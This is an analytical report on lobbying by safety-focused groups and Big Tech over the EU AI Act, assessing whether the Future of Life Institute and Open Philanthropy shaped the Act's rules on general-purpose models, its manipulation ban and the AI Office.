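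The five largest American technology companies spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, roughly 78 times as much. Meta declared €10 million, and Microsoft, Apple and Amazon declared €7 million each, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a summary of a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Companies declare their spending in bands, and the researchers used the bottom of nearly every band, so the real totals are probably higher. They also counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists for the whole digital industry, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

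The ratio of 78 to 1 compares figures that may come from different years, and the companies' figure covers lobbying on every digital law that affects them, not just AI. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives the same study's total for the industry as €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, so figures from 2025 overstate the industry's spending during the trilogues.

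The ratio also understates the institute's spending, because it leaves out money the institute gave to others. Adding the €365,000 grant to The Future Society would lower the ratio to about 43 to 1, although that group did not spend all its money on Brussels. The institute's total spending in 2025 was $46.2 million, or about €39 million, which is more than the companies' figure in the ratio, but that total is worldwide and more than half of it went on grants to other organisations. On any reasonable count of lobbying in Brussels, the companies outspent the institute many times over.

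### What a lobbying register misses

A lobbying register is meant to record attempts to influence officials, so it is a poor guide to philanthropy. A foundation that pays for a course, a research paper or a young analyst's salary can affect which arguments officials hear, and from whom, without lobbying anyone. If a Talos fellow took a placement with a lobbying group, Open Philanthropy could be paying for work at an organisation it had never funded directly, and the group's list of contributors might not show that support.

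Even direct lobbying is only partly recorded. The Commission publishes meetings with commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, but LobbyFacts warns that it does not routinely do so for the lower-level staff who often handle the detail of a law. Campaigners quoted in *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) want a legally binding register with penalties for inaccurate entries. In its German register entry, the Future of Life Institute reported no lobbying costs or lobbying staff for 2025, but it named three people who lobby for it and described meetings with members of the Bundestag.

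Better records would show who paid the groups, but wouldn't establish who chose the policies they lobbied for. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy wondered whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by favouring countries with lower safety standards. A funder with that doubt was poorly placed to dictate a position on foundation models. It could still choose grantees whose views it liked, which seems the likelier way for a foundation to influence policy because it requires no instructions.

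At the Future of Life Institute, a donor's influence has had little to do with the size of the gift. An older version of the institute's finances page listed Tallinn as the only donor who influenced its positions, because he is one of its five directors. Buterin gave far more, without conditions, and the institute says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. He publicly broke with it in March 2026, which suggests he had not been setting its policies.

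## Whether the groups changed the rules on foundation models

The Future of Life Institute lobbied for two main changes to the AI Act: duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and a ban on manipulative AI that went beyond "subliminal" techniques. The final law contains a version of each. This doesn't show that the institute caused either change, because lawmakers may have already agreed with it or followed others' advice.

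### The requests and the legal text

The table sets the institute's requests from 2022 and 2023 beside three versions of the law.

| Request | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | None specific to them | Risk reduction, documentation, data governance, cybersecurity and registration for foundation models | Documentation and copyright duties, plus testing and risk reduction for the most capable models |
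| Assessment of these models by an outside body | No | No | No |
| Checks on customers | No | No | No |
| A ban on manipulation by any technique | Subliminal techniques only | Also "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques | Same as Parliament's |
| A ban that covers harm to society at large | No | Groups of people, but not society | Groups of people, but not society |

The Commission's ban covered only subliminal techniques used in order to distort behaviour, and only if they caused or were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. A separate clause protected people who were vulnerable because of their age or a disability. In the Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), Risto Uuk argued that most AI would escape the ban, since a stimulus counts as subliminal only if it lasts less than 50 milliseconds. He imagined a system that uses sensors to work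 out when someone last filled a water bottle, then shows them a soft-drink advert when they are thirsty. The advert isn't subliminal because the person can see it, even if they have no idea why it appeared then. Uuk wanted to delete the reference to subliminal techniques and extend the ban to cover harm to society.

The Future of Life Institute also opposed making intent a condition. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) cited internal Facebook research from 2018, in which automated recommendations accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups, although nobody had designed them to do that.

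By late April 2023, the wording had added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and covered systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, according to a table in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023). The final Article 5 is nearly identical. Parliament's amendments introduced the manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

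The institute therefore got a wider ban, but a narrower one than it had drafted. Its text would have covered any technique that significantly distorted behaviour. The Act's ban applies only if the system also impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make one they would not otherwise have made.

Uuk named several groups that had raised similar objections in the Commission's 2021 consultation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, wanted to remove the subliminal condition. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, opposed the words "in order to" because they required proof of intent, and complained that the ban left out economic harm. Google and Facebook also said that "subliminal" was unclear. The final Act covers significant harm of any kind, which includes financial loss under the Commission's guidelines. BEUC can therefore claim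 at least as much credit for the result as the institute, whose request to cover societal harm failed. Tudorache, who was pushing for a broader ban by late 2022, could have taken the idea from any of them.

Covering general-purpose models took more than a change of wording, because the Commission's draft sorted AI systems mainly by use. A system for screening job applicants could count as high-risk, but a model that can screen applicants, write poems and summarise contracts has no single use. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes this as the basic difficulty of fitting such models into the law.

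In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute proposed articles on general-purpose AI systems in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*. Makers of these systems would have had to meet the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have had to look for foreseeable misuse, give customers safety information, keep checking for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. An approved outside body would have assessed each system before it went on sale. The institute argued that a small European company building a product on an American model couldn't inspect or repair that model, so the duties should fall on the model's maker.

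The Future of Life Institute noted that Slovenia, which chaired the Council's negotiations in late 2021, had already introduced an article on general-purpose AI. It credited the argument about small companies to ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, and said that Axel Voss had suggested a version of its definition. Voss's adviser, Kai Zenner, later praised the institute's expertise to Politico, so the institute clearly had access to Voss's office. It may have influenced Voss's draft or built on it. The dates don't show which, because the institute also lists a position paper on the Act from August 2021.

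Parliament's committees came close to the institute's position in 2023. According to Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’*, their text required makers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy throughout development. Makers would also have had to ensure adequate cybersecurity, register their models and give instructions to companies building on them. The committees added duties on copyright and sustainability that were not in the institute's 2022 proposal, but did not adopt its call for outside assessment. The full Parliament then approved its position on the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

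In July, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) welcomed the duties the committees had set out but still called for outside assessment. Brakel and Uuk also wanted companies to check who their customers were and how they used the models, much as banks do. They asked lawmakers to treat foundation models and other general-purpose systems alike, because they feared that a company might otherwise avoid the heavier rules by refusing to let European businesses build on its model and selling only a finished product.

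### Two tiers and a computing threshold

The final Act used one definition for all general-purpose models, as the institute had wanted, and divided them into two tiers.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office and give useful information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

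For models with systemic risk, *Article 55* adds four duties:

- Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people deliberately try to make it fail.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks.
- Record and report serious incidents.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

These companies also have to notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. This is the closest the scheme comes to the registration the institute requested.

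A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes this when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission said the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimated that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it.

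The institute did not ask for a computing threshold in its May 2022 proposal or its July 2023 position paper. In October 2023, some negotiators suggested a separate tier for "very capable foundation models". The origin of the idea is unclear, but the texts give no reason to credit it to the institute.

Still, people worried about catastrophic risk had reason to be pleased with the upper tier. Soon after the political agreement, an Open Philanthropy employee whose work covered the EU wrote that these people had hoped for rules on all sufficiently capable models, with no open-source exemption from the most important requirements. The final Act largely provides this, but the employee did not say that any group had brought it about.

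Similar wording doesn't settle the question either. The Act defines general-purpose models "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and the institute's suggested definition had "irrespective of how it is placed on the market", but Brakel and Uuk had assembled their definition from the Council's and Parliament's texts. The institute had also taken the idea of systemic risk from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

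The institute's failures are more informative. Article 55 lets companies test their own models, and neither it nor Article 53 requires them to check their customers. If the institute could have dictated the rules, they would presumably have required the outside assessment it had requested since early 2022.

### ChatGPT and the rush to finish

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, blames the timing of ChatGPT for part of the result. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* recounts what he told the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025. ChatGPT arrived when the Council was a week from finishing its draft, and it created "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". Lawmakers wanted to show voters that they were acting before the terms of the Parliament and Commission ended in 2024, so they added a section on general-purpose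 models to a nearly finished law.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Council adopted its position on 6 December, according to European Sources Online. That position already covered general-purpose systems, and ministers had almost certainly begun work on those provisions before ChatGPT's release. The provisions were weaker than what followed, because they left much of the detail to later legislation and exempted companies that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. ChatGPT therefore can't explain why the EU took up the subject, but it explains well why Parliament went so much further within months. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, called the duties for foundation models perhaps the biggest change from the earlier drafts.

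Mazzini's explanation also allows that the institute may have had some influence, because it had helped to spread the fears he describes. In March 2023 it published an open letter, signed by Musk among others, that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. Silicon Continent mentions the letter alongside a speech that September by Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, who warned that AI might cause human extinction. Ariel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, watched Parliament's debate the day before its June vote. Ariel was surprised that many speakers mentioned open letters and existential risk, and wrote that transparency and fairness "took a back seat, to some extent".

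This is some of the best evidence that the institute affected the politics of the Act, and it concerns a public campaign. It's weaker evidence that the institute changed the text. The committees had approved the duties for foundation models before the debate, and speakers often borrow a topical argument for something they already support. The majority was also 471, so the result didn't depend on many members changing their minds.

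### Critics of the existential-risk camp who wanted similar rules

In 2023 the AI Now Institute, with people from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the Mozilla Foundation and Yale, published a brief arguing that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and organisations signed it. One of its lead authors was Timnit Gebru of DAIR, among the best-known critics of effective altruism's approach to AI. She and her colleagues were concerned with harms that AI was already causing.

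Their reasoning was close to the institute's. They argued that companies using a model can't properly fix problems that began with its data or design, so the law has to cover its development as well. They also thought that developers shouldn't escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, the same loophole Brakel and Uuk attacked in the Council's text. Zenner gave a similar rationale for Parliament's approach, calling it a "holistic value chain" perspective, meaning the law should deal with risks wherever they arise between the original developer and the final user.

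The two camps differed over testing. The AI Now brief warned lawmakers against endorsing narrow evaluation methods that could become a superficial box-ticking exercise. Article 55 relies on evaluations that follow "standardised protocols", so Gebru and her colleagues didn't get everything they wanted either. The documentation duties suit both camps, while the testing duties in the upper tier are closer to what people worried about catastrophe wanted.

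The groups weren't entirely independent, since the Future of Life Institute's list of documents includes a civil society letter on general-purpose systems from October 2022. If the institute organised other groups, some of their influence was also the institute's. But Gebru and AI Now hardly needed its encouragement to criticise large AI companies. Parliament would probably have regulated foundation models without the institute, though the institute's early drafting may have made that easier.

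### The attempt to remove the rules

In the months after Parliament's vote, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding duties for foundation models, and for some weeks in November 2023 it looked as though the final law might leave out those duties.

In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, published in Social Europe, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory described the lobbying behind this shift. The AI start-ups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, pressed their governments to resist. Mistral had put Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs with good access to President Emmanuel Macron, in charge of its EU relations. O also helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In October, French, German and Italian officials met representatives of the technology industry.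 Afterwards, Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly" rules that included general-purpose AI.

Corporate interests also had far more meetings, which fits the large gap in lobbying budgets. By Vranken's count, they accounted for 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI in 2023, and industry accounted for 86% of those held by senior Commission officials.

Negotiators nonetheless kept the duties in the agreement they reached on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues describe as a 36-hour marathon. Mistral and its allies had excellent access and the backing of powerful governments, but they did not get the rules removed. They did better on details such as the open-source exemption in the lower tier. The exemption was useful to Mistral, which released some of its models openly, although other supporters of open-source software had wanted one too.

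The survival of the rules is weak evidence that the safety groups influenced the outcome. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute campaigned publicly to keep the rules, and The Future Society was meeting commissioners' cabinets that autumn. But Parliament's negotiators already had a strong mandate to defend the duties, critics of Big Tech such as Vranken were also fighting for them, and the approaching elections gave everyone a reason to compromise. A meeting in those weeks shows that a group had access, and its support for the final rules shows that it agreed with them, but neither is evidence of what the negotiators would have done without the group.

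### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

The Act left many decisions for later. Companies that don't adopt the Code of Practice must show by other means that they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. The definition of systemic risk covers public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so the people who write and apply the detailed rules have a good deal of choice about which dangers to prioritize.

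Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that most concrete progress on worst-case risks, arguably including the draft Code, came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". This is an unusually direct claim of influence from someone at the foundation, but he did not name the people or say who had paid them. He was arguing that their work had achieved more than public campaigns.

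In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found instead that large technology companies had weakened the Code. Both conclusions could be right, since safety specialists might have shaped an early draft that companies later weakened. The observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had reason to look for company influence, but its finding makes it hard to argue that the safety groups controlled the process.

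After the political agreement in December 2023, the Open Philanthropy employee who had written about it encouraged people concerned about catastrophic risks to consider working for the AI Office, which enforces the rules. In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported that many officials in the safety unit had links to effective altruism. He contrasted the movement's priorities with those of an AI ethics tradition centred on human rights, and wrote that the movement's "catastrophe-focused risk agenda holds increasing sway".

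It was a comment piece, and he wrote only that this agenda "could" influence how the EU regulates AI companies. A link to effective altruism might mean anything from a past job to an interest in the movement's ideas, and it doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy's money got an official the post. Officials in a safety unit would also have to address catastrophic risks whatever their personal views, because Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks. Their views would matter more when they had to choose, for example, between investigating a model's help with biological weapons and its effects on discrimination. A pattern in those choices would be better evidence of influence than the officials' backgrounds.
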